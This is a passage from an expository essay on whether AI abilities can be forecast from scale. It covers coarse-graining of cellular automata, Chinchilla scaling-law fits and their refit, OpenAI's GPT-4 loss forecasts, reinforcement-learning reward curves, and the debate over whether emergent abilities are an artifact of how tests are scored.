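| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. To run the check, we work out what must come before three 1s in a row. Under rule 146, each 1 must come from 111, 100 or 001. If the leftmost 1 comes from 001, the next cell's pattern starts with 01, and the rule turns both such patterns into 0. If the leftmost comes from 100, the next cell must come from 001, so the third cell's pattern starts with 01 and gives 0. The leftmost must therefore come from 111, which means the other two must as well, so three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row.

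By the same reasoning, the five 1s must come from seven, and the seven from nine. After three steps, the middle block is all 1s only if all nine cells in the three blocks started as 1s. At the coarse level, a block becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1, which is rule 128.

The block size matters. The check fails for blocks of two cells if a block counts as 1 only when it is 11. The cells 00 11 00 and 00 11 01 have the same coarse values, 0, 1 and 0, but after two steps of rule 146 the middle block is 11 in the first case and 10 in the second, so its coarse value is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

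Rule 128 does have a shortcut that avoids simulating every step. A stretch of 1s loses one block at each end per coarse step, so a stretch of 100 blocks disappears after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of the original rule.

This prediction holds even though the details are unpredictable in practice. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of the starting row and found that the difference between the two histories grew in a complicated pattern without limit in space or time. Yet when the coarse description records both versions of the segment as 0, the two coarse histories are identical. They compare this to a chaotic system with two regimes, where a coarse description can record which regime the system is in and ignore its exact path within that regime.

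### What a successful coarse description can leave out

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including many that look random. They do not know whether the other 16 could be coarse-grained with more computing power or not at all. The search grows quickly with block size, from 65,534 useful ways to sort blocks of four cells into two values to more than four billion for blocks of five.

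Some of these successes are more useful than others. The coarse version of rule 146 predicts only what happens to solid stretches of 1s. If each cell starts as 0 or 1 at random, a block will be 111 after nine steps only if 21 cells in a row started as 1s, and the chance of that is about one in two million. The coarse version therefore almost always predicts that no solid blocks will remain, which is correct but not very useful.

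Rule 110 is a more extreme case. It is a universal computer, and Israeli and Goldenfeld describe it as the only elementary rule proven to be irreducible. They found that it never generates the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If that sequence counts as 1 and every other block of five counts as 0, the coarse row is all 0s from the first step on. They admit that this predictable behaviour is trivial, since it reveals nothing about the automaton's computation.

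Some coarse descriptions capture what an observer would care about. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. The coarse version groups the cells into blocks of two and records whether each block has no cars, one car or two. It tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams without recording the position of each car.

It is common for an automaton to have some coarse description. In further experiments on random automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the chance of finding one approached certainty as the blocks grew larger. They suggest that this is because a small rule table contains too little information to make large-scale behaviour complicated, but they have no formal proof.

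The experiments show that an irreducible system can still have predictable features. This contradicts a sweeping reading of Wolfram's claim, but Wolfram himself ended his 1985 paper by allowing that people might still find questions that simpler computations can answer. The experiments do not show that a forecaster's question will be one of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which projections are valid, and the observer can choose only among those. Someone who wants to know whether a model will be able to add three-digit numbers has already chosen a projection, and it may not be a valid one.

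They required the coarse rule to be right for every possible starting state, which is stricter than a forecaster needs. A forecast of a test score can be useful even if it is off by a few points.

### Large-scale averages that no algorithm can compute

Even averages are not always predictable. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proves this for certain infinite Ising lattices with a repeating pattern of interactions. The magnetisation of these lattices, the share of sites in one of the two states, is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every such lattice, however long it runs.

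They proved it by designing a magnet that works as a computer. It is made of small blocks of sites whose lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation, with the inputs along one edge and the outputs along the opposite one. When these blocks tile the lattice, each layer represents one time step of a cellular automaton, and a magnetic field along the lattice's edge sets the starting row. They also added larger "magnifier" blocks that fill up with 0s or 1s depending on the value passing through. If the magnifiers are large enough, the magnetisation of the whole lattice reveals what share of the automaton's cells are 1 over its entire infinite history. For a universal automaton, no algorithm can compute that share in every case.

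This goes further than Wolfram's argument, because the unpredictable quantity is the kind of average that physicists normally use. But the proof covers a class of lattices that includes ones Gu and colleagues designed to be difficult, and they note that physicists can solve many periodic Ising models in practice.

The proof also requires an infinite lattice. A lattice of 100 sites has 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁰, so a computer with enough time could calculate the energy of each one and find the magnetisation of the one with the lowest energy. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists regard the behaviour of any finite system as computable. They reply that physicists understand real materials through concepts that apply strictly only to infinite systems.

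Phase transitions, such as melting or the loss of magnetism, are the main example. Kadanoff explains why a finite system cannot undergo a phase transition in the strict sense of a mathematically sudden change. Physicists calculate the free energy from the logarithm of a sum that has one smooth exponential term for each arrangement of the system. If there are finitely many arrangements, the sum is positive and smooth, so its logarithm and the free energy are smooth too. This was still controversial in 1937, when the chairman of a scientific meeting in the Netherlands put a related question to a vote.

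A finite system can still change very steeply. As an extreme case, suppose that N sites are locked together so that they all point up or all point down. In a magnetic field of strength h, in suitable units, their average direction is

m = (e^(Nh) − e^(−Nh)) / (e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh))

With one site, m rises from −0.9 to 0.9 as the field goes from about −1.5 to 1.5. With a million sites, the same rise happens as the field goes from about −0.0000015 to 0.0000015, so anyone measuring at ordinary intervals would record a jump.

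A neural network has finitely many weights and trains for finitely many steps, so someone can always find out what it can do by training and testing it. Proofs about infinite systems therefore do not show that its abilities are unknowable. The obstacle for a forecaster is the amount of computation needed, which can be prohibitive in finite systems too. A cellular automaton with a row of N two-state cells has 2^N possible states, so it must start repeating itself within 2^N steps. But Wolfram argues that if the automaton is universal, probably no general method can predict its fate with an amount of computation that stays manageable as N grows. His claim again covers all possible starting states, while a developer needs to forecast one family of models trained on similar text.

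### Whether a trained network has such variables

Gases and magnets consist of vast numbers of identical parts, but Krakauer and colleagues argue that language models belong to a different category. They use "knowledge-out" for emergence in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure. For example, a quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms bond, without any designer or learning process aiming for that result. They use "knowledge-in" for emergence in systems such as brains, economies and language models, which absorb structure from a complex environment.

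Water molecules all behave alike, but training adjusts each weight of a network individually, and much of the resulting structure comes from the training text. The "scale" on the horizontal axis of a chart of model abilities also differs from temperature, because it stands for billions of interdependent weights, a huge body of human writing, or both. Two models at the same point on that axis may therefore differ in ways that matter for forecasting.

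Krakauer and colleagues say the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold. They discuss possible cases of each in neural networks, including transformers, the design behind most language models.

| Condition | What would meet it | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Language models whose test loss fell as an internal structure for syntax formed |
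| Criticality | A rapid or sudden change produces an organisation that needs a new description | An image network whose internal encoding changed form when its test loss peaked |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation to work better | A network with an internal picture of a game board |
| Novel bases | A small set of internal building blocks can encode a wide range of data | Units for abstractions in some transformers |
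| Generalisation | Abilities from one task carry over to different tasks | Language models that predicted the course of mathematical systems over time with no extra training |

The board-game network is OthelloGPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues call this a possible case of emergence through compression, but they note that another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less compact than it first appeared. They also think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves.

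Krakauer and colleagues are stricter still about evidence from test scores. A sudden rise in accuracy does not show that the network has reorganised internally, because a program may fail until its last missing piece is in place and then work. Outsiders usually don't know what was in the training data, so they often cannot rule out that a model memorised similar examples. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete. They also quote researchers at Anthropic who found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts, which suggests that describing a model with a few variables will be difficult.

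### Objections to their criterion

Krakauer and colleagues' minimum requirement for emergence is a coarse description that is shorter than the detailed one and still predicts the system. They cite Israeli and Goldenfeld in support, but those experiments suggest that almost every cellular automaton has a valid coarse description at a large enough scale. Even rule 110 would pass, because a description that tracks only the pattern 01010 can correctly predict that it never comes back. The requirement is informative only if it specifies how much of the interesting behaviour the coarse variables must capture, and Krakauer and colleagues set no threshold. They do acknowledge that their conditions are not sufficient and that scientists have no single accepted definition of emergence.

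It is also unclear how the criterion should apply to systems that people design or train. Krakauer and colleagues point out that all engineered systems, such as calculators, have to hide irrelevant details, but people rarely call them emergent, because someone designed them to behave that way. They add that one would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training "programs" it into a network. Yet their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocks of birds and the visual system, which evolution or learning shaped. Language models fall between these cases, since developers train them to predict text and may never have aimed at a particular ability such as addition. Two researchers could therefore accept all five conditions and still disagree about whether addition is emergent.

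For forecasting, the bigger problem is that the criterion requires looking inside a network, which is possible only after training. It also concerns the variables a network uses to solve problems, whereas a forecaster needs variables that describe how training turns out. These may exist even if the network contains no neat internal model. A network that relies on a large collection of heuristics could have a very predictable average score, for the same reason that a gas has a predictable pressure, provided its successes and failures are mostly independent. Conversely, a network might learn an elegant method of addition at a point in training that nobody could have predicted.

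Their warning about test scores still holds. If a model gets sums right because it has memorised them, a forecaster who assumes it has learned a general method will overestimate how well it will do on longer sums. Looking inside the model could reveal the mistake.

### Applying the single-valued check to training runs

A forecaster can adapt Israeli and Goldenfeld's check to AI training. The coarse description might consist of the number of weights, the number of tokens and the rough make-up of the data. Runs that match on these variables but differ in seed are like detailed states with the same coarse value. If the runs give nearly the same result, the description is good enough to predict that result. If their results differ more than that, the forecaster has to add a variable, settle for a probability or choose something else to predict.

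The same coarse description can be enough to predict one result but not another. It works well for a language model's loss, which hardly varies between random seeds, and less well for some individual benchmark scores, which vary much more.

Varying the seed tests only part of the description. Suppose two developers train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, but one filters out every page that contains arithmetic. Their models' losses on general text might be close, but their scores on addition probably would not be. To predict the addition scores, a forecaster would need to add another variable to the description, such as the amount of arithmetic in the data. The forecaster would not know which variable to add for an ability that nobody has thought of.

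Israeli and Goldenfeld could check every possible block, but a developer can carry out only a sample of the possible training runs, nearly all of them small. A description that works for small models may fail for large ones. Scaling laws are formulas that give a model's loss from its size, data and computation, and forecasters who fit them have to assume that they will still hold for larger models.

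## Forecasting training loss and other aggregates

Forecasters predict a model's loss better than anything else a developer might want to know before training. They train small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the planned size. The curve uses a very coarse description of the run, often just the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D.

### From small models to a forecast

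1. Train models of several sizes on several amounts of data, with the design and data mix planned for the large run.
2. Find good settings for each combination, so that a badly chosen learning rate doesn't distort the curve. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) describes keeping only the lowest-loss settings for each pair of N and D.
3. Set the largest runs aside, fit a formula to the rest, and measure how far it misses the runs set aside. This gives a first estimate of the error.
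4. Refit the formula to all the runs, put in the planned N and D, and write down the forecast with its error before training.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known formula of this kind. At the AI company DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used the form

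L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Both are power laws, so each doubling of N or D shrinks the corresponding term by a constant percentage. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants by minimising the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses, using a method that limits the influence of unusual runs.

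They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model with this loss gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, taking the geometric average.

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice on model size. It used as much computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, because its extra weights lower the loss by 0.03 but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of documents. This supports the formula's ranking of the two models but does not test its figure of 1.94 for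 Chinchilla. The researchers also warned that Chinchilla might have seen more of the test material, because it was trained on over four times as much text.

### How much the constants depend on the fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart, using the position and colour of each dot to estimate each loss to within about 0.01. Their best fit had quite different constants from the original. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each fit to the Chinchilla case.

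| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 |
| Refit without five unusual runs | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |
| Refit with those five runs | 1.89 | 463.3 | 0.345 | 12,530 | 0.452 | 2.01 |

Part of the discrepancy came from rounding. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term in the worked example from 0.142 to 0.163. The rest arose because the DeepMind researchers' original fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants, as they confirmed.

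B varies thirtyfold between these fits, but the forecast ranges only from 1.92 to 2.01 because changes in the other constants offset most of the difference. That range is still larger than the effect of the random seed, which changed the loss by only about 0.008 in the small model described earlier. The fits also disagree more as they extrapolate further. For a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the unrounded original fit gives 1.79 and the refit without the unusual runs gives 1.88.

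The fits disagree much more about how to divide a budget between weights and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget the loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028 in the refit, so its 20 tokens per weight were close to ideal. The unrounded original constants give 0.029 and 0.041, so by those constants a smaller model trained on more data would have been better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that they imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods gave about 20.

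The original fit also had very narrow error ranges, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate would have required about 600,000 training runs. To get more realistic ranges, they refitted the formula to 4,000 random resamplings of the data. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, their results are compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts for a model that was then among the most capable. The first was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted

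L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of computation can remove. The models in the fit had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate. A chart shows the match, but OpenAI states no error figure, and it kept the model's size, data and computation secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

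The second forecast was for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that solve it. For a group of problems, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = qC^(−k)

with positive constants q and k, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and registered its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

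This success covers only problems that small models could solve occasionally. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model used had solved at least once in many attempts. The method therefore could not forecast an ability that the smaller models completely lacked.

OpenAI also reported a task on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. In Hindsight Neglect, the model is given a description of a bet and its outcome, and has to determine whether the person was right to take the bet. The correct answer depends on the odds, not the outcome. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and accuracy had been falling as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published no forecast for this task, so the reversal isn't a failed forecast, but it shows that a consistent trend across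 several models can still change direction.

### Why a total can be smooth when its parts are not

GPT-3's addition scores rose steeply while its loss fell smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes how both could happen. It assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills and facts, called quanta, and that a network either has or lacks each one. In this model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and usefulness follows a power law. The kth quantum matters for a share p_k of all tokens, with p_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

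Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. Once a network has learned n skills, its average loss is

L = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Adding up k^(−(α+1)) for every k above n gives about n^(−α)/α, so the loss equals a plus a power-law term, which is a constant times n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the power-law term has the same form as the second term of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

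The network learns each skill suddenly, but each one reduces the total loss too little for the drop to be visible. With α = 0.34, learning the thousandth skill removes about 0.03 per cent of the loss that the network could still remove at that point.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each one, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the overall loss followed a smooth power law. The curve was rougher when they varied the size of the network, possibly because the starting weights influenced which subtasks it learned.

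The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, a set of models with published weights, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on several skills, but they admit that learning may simply be gradual and that some apparent jumps could be noise, since they had only one run at each size. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights mattered for predicting them, to roughly identify the skills. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the theory, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

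The theory's prediction for the data exponent β fits poorly. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, β should equal α/(α+1). For α = 0.35 that is 0.26, well below the 0.37 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model predicts the exponent for network size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of skills from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

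Michaud and colleagues have therefore shown that loss can fall smoothly while a model learns individual skills abruptly, but not that language models learn this way. If they do, a forecaster might be able to estimate when a model will learn a skill based on how often that skill helps to predict the training text. The forecaster would need to identify the skill in advance and know which tokens depend on it.

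### Loss curves with a common shape

The formulas so far predict where training ends. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the path there can be equally regular. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and on small images turned into sequences, giving each model the amount of data that made best use of its computation. They then rescaled every loss curve:

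ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀)/(L(1) − L₀)

Here x is the fraction of training completed, L(1) is the run's final loss and L₀ is the estimated loss that no model could remove. After rescaling, the curves for all sizes lay almost exactly on top of one another. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the curves for different sizes differed less than those from repeated runs of one size with different seeds. This held for up to the last half of training.

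The balance condition above explains the simplest case, a constant learning rate. At the best training length, the data term B/D^β equals α/β times the size term A/N^α. A fraction x of the way through, the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−β). Dividing by the final value cancels the size term and leaves

ℓ(x) = ((α/β)x^(−β) + 1)/((α/β) + 1)

N no longer appears, so models of every size have the same curve. Other learning-rate schedules change the shape of the curve, but all sizes still share it.

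The shared shape is more useful for catching mistakes than for forecasting the final loss. It cannot forecast that loss by itself, because the rescaling uses each run's own final loss, which is unknown until the run ends. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for all sizes of a simpler network, instead of adjusting it, the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. A developer could see from the separation that the settings were scaling badly before paying for the large run.

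### Where loss forecasts fail

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted it for C4, a collection of web pages, and the new constants give a loss of 2.02 for the Chinchilla case instead of 1.94. Neither figure is wrong, since some text is harder to predict than other text, but a forecaster who changes the data mix needs new constants. The best way to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and tokens depends less on the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on computer code, close to their main result.

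A change in settings can mislead a forecaster just as badly. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times more computation, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 for ten times the computation. They traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. The earlier study had used one long schedule for every run and recorded losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a short run with its own complete schedule would have achieved, which made small amounts of data look less useful than they were. In a direct test with equal computation, Hoffmann and colleagues' 2.8-billion-weight model beat one of 4.74 billion weights, the size the earlier rule favoured.

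Their own formula becomes less reliable far outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described all of the runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to runs that used less computation, its predictions for the larger runs got worse as the gap in computation grew. In *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error far beyond the fitted range was about three times its error within the range for one collection of runs, and about six times for another. Yet the formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in both collections, so a close fit to small models is weak evidence of how far the curve can be extended.

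Hoffmann and colleagues had seen a sign of this. Lines fitted to their smallest, middle and largest runs had different slopes, so the true relationship was slightly curved. OpenAI's forecast across a factor of 10,000 shows that long extrapolations can work, but it was only one forecast, and the company had designed its training methods to scale predictably.

### Reward curves in reinforcement learning

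For reinforcement learning, forecasters predict the reward instead of the loss. When the reward is the share of correct answers, it cannot exceed 1, so its curve has to flatten. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the reward at the start, A is now the ceiling that the reward approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the reward has risen by half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one of their experiments B was about 2, which means the model achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid.

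They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. The same method worked for a larger model, with the curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours and extended to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 either way on the curve's ceiling.

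This forecast is much easier than OpenAI's because it extends a single run by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI predicted a new model from others trained with thousands of times less compute. If a run is already far past C_mid, little of the gain remains, and almost any flattening curve will look accurate. Khatri and colleagues leave forecasting across model sizes and amounts of pre-training to future work.

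The ceiling also depends on technical details that a coarse description would omit. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who picks the early leader may choose the wrong one. The forecasts concern problems like those used in training. With small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the reward on problems held back from training was still rising.

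In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of such curves varied with the mix of training problems and the subject tested. They trained two base models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

Reinforcement learning can raise one average on a benchmark while lowering another. Cheng and colleagues often found, especially in mathematics, that it raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Before training, the model had occasionally solved some hard problems by methods that it used less afterwards. On a task called BoxNet, where the Qwen model had rarely succeeded before training, both measures rose. The share solved in one attempt went from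 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share solved in 1,024 attempts went from 34 to 51 per cent. A forecast of a score after reinforcement learning therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets.

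## Deciding whether a jump in test scores is real

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, but its score on a particular test may stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. The model may have changed abruptly, or it may have improved gradually without the improvement showing in its score. A forecaster needs to know which, because if the improvement was gradual, better measurements of small models might make the rise predictable.

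### The jumps that Wei and colleagues collected

To find abilities that only larger models have, Wei and colleagues looked for tasks on which models scored no better than guessing up to some size and well above guessing beyond it. One example, which Ganguli and colleagues also discuss, is three-digit addition. Small versions of GPT-3 scored under 1 per cent, the version with 13 billion weights scored 8 per cent, and the version with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Four- and five-digit addition appeared only at 175 billion. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed 68 billion weights to score well above zero on a similar set of arithmetic problems.

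The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did little better than guessing, while a version of PaLM with only 62 billion weights beat chance. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3, a later model with 8 billion weights, solved every problem on a test of simple addition. The threshold of 13 billion weights for addition therefore applies to GPT-3, not to language models in general.

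Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their findings, which is that a test accepting only perfect answers could hide small improvements that build on one another. On six tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models that scored close to chance. But they noted that this didn't explain why the scores eventually rose or let them predict the model size at which that would happen.

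### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a simple calculation. Suppose the correct answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting the whole answer right is then

accuracy = p × p × … × p = p^k

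The table shows what happens as p rises, for answers of five and 20 tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 tokens right | 3.1% | 32.8% | 59.0% | 77.4% | 95.1% |
| All 20 tokens right | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12.2% | 35.8% | 81.8% |
| Average number wrong out of 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

When every token must be correct, a model that gets half the tokens right scores only 3 per cent on five-token answers and practically nothing on 20-token answers. If the test is scored by the number of wrong tokens instead, progress looks steady.

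To connect this to model size, let ℓ be the loss on each token of the answer, so that p = e^(−ℓ) and

accuracy = e^(−kℓ)

Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that ℓ falls as a power law in the number of weights. GPT-3's addition scores allow a rough check, since −ln of the accuracy equals kℓ. This is 2.53 at 13 billion weights and 0.22 at 175 billion, so the loss on the answer fell by a factor of about 11 while the model grew by a factor of 13.5. That corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.93. Extended back to 6 billion weights, it gives an accuracy of about half a per cent, which fits the scores of the smaller versions. One smooth curve can therefore account for all the figures, but this is weak confirmation because a power law has two adjustable constants and can always pass through two points.

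The scoring rule is only part of the explanation. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss on general text, the term for model size has an exponent of 0.34. If the loss on addition had fallen that slowly, the model would have needed about 1,300 times more weights to get from 8 to 80 per cent, which is too gradual a rise to call a jump. The loss on addition must therefore have fallen much faster than the loss on general text.

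The assumption that tokens are independent is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest version got 100 per cent of two-digit sums right but 80.2 per cent of three-digit sums. If the chance of getting each digit right were the same in both, the model would have got all the three-digit sums right too, so its accuracy per digit must be lower on the longer sums.

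Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single letter. A model usually gets one point if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and none otherwise. If the strongest wrong option has a probability of 0.30, raising the correct one from 0.29 to 0.31 turns a failure into a success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as applying a threshold τ to a continuous score Z, so that the test measures only how often Z exceeds τ. Although the result on a single question flips at once, the average over thousands of questions rises steeply only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

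### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by giving two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure the models improved steadily with size.

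They also generated more test problems. A model that gets one sum in 200 right has a 61 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, so a small test can miss a weak ability. On the larger tests, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^k predicts. But the evidence for smoothness has the same weakness as the original evidence for a jump. They tested only four models, none between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so the results cannot show what happens in that gap.

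Their second test used BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers put together. For each combination of task, measure and model family, they divided the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so a high value suggests a jump. At most five of the 39 preferred measures showed any jumps. In a separate list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, the multiple-choice rule and a measure requiring an exact match with the target text accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed jumps. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses these two measures, since the most widely used measures would show the most jumps even if they didn't cause them.

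Rescoring the same results is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump under the multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options. The jumps disappeared. They also pointed out that anyone who searches through a large number of results will find some jumps by luck. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks by their count, and with some 40 measures and ten model families, that makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives a million).

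Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of photographs with an error below a cut-off they chose rose sharply at a certain size. They produced a similar effect in networks that recognise handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

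The image experiments prove that the choice of measure can create a jump in scores when the underlying error has none, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the emergent abilities reported up to then may well have been a mirage, and they explicitly leave open the possibility that language models can have such abilities.

### Users may need the whole answer to be right

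One reply is that the calculation is correct but doesn't matter. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports the view of Jason Wei and others that the earlier claims were sound, because in arithmetic only the right answer counts. The article illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum of 100 and 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34, but neither is useful to someone who needs the total for an invoice.

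This reply is correct about usefulness. If a program has to run or a sum has to balance, the all-or-nothing score measures how useful the model is, and its steep rise is a real change for users. But the rise may still have been predictable. A forecaster who can measure p in small models, and knows how it grows, can calculate when p^k will become large. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under one measure and grows steadily under a finer one. For forecasting, whether we call the ability emergent matters less than whether anyone could have used the finer measure in advance.

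### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

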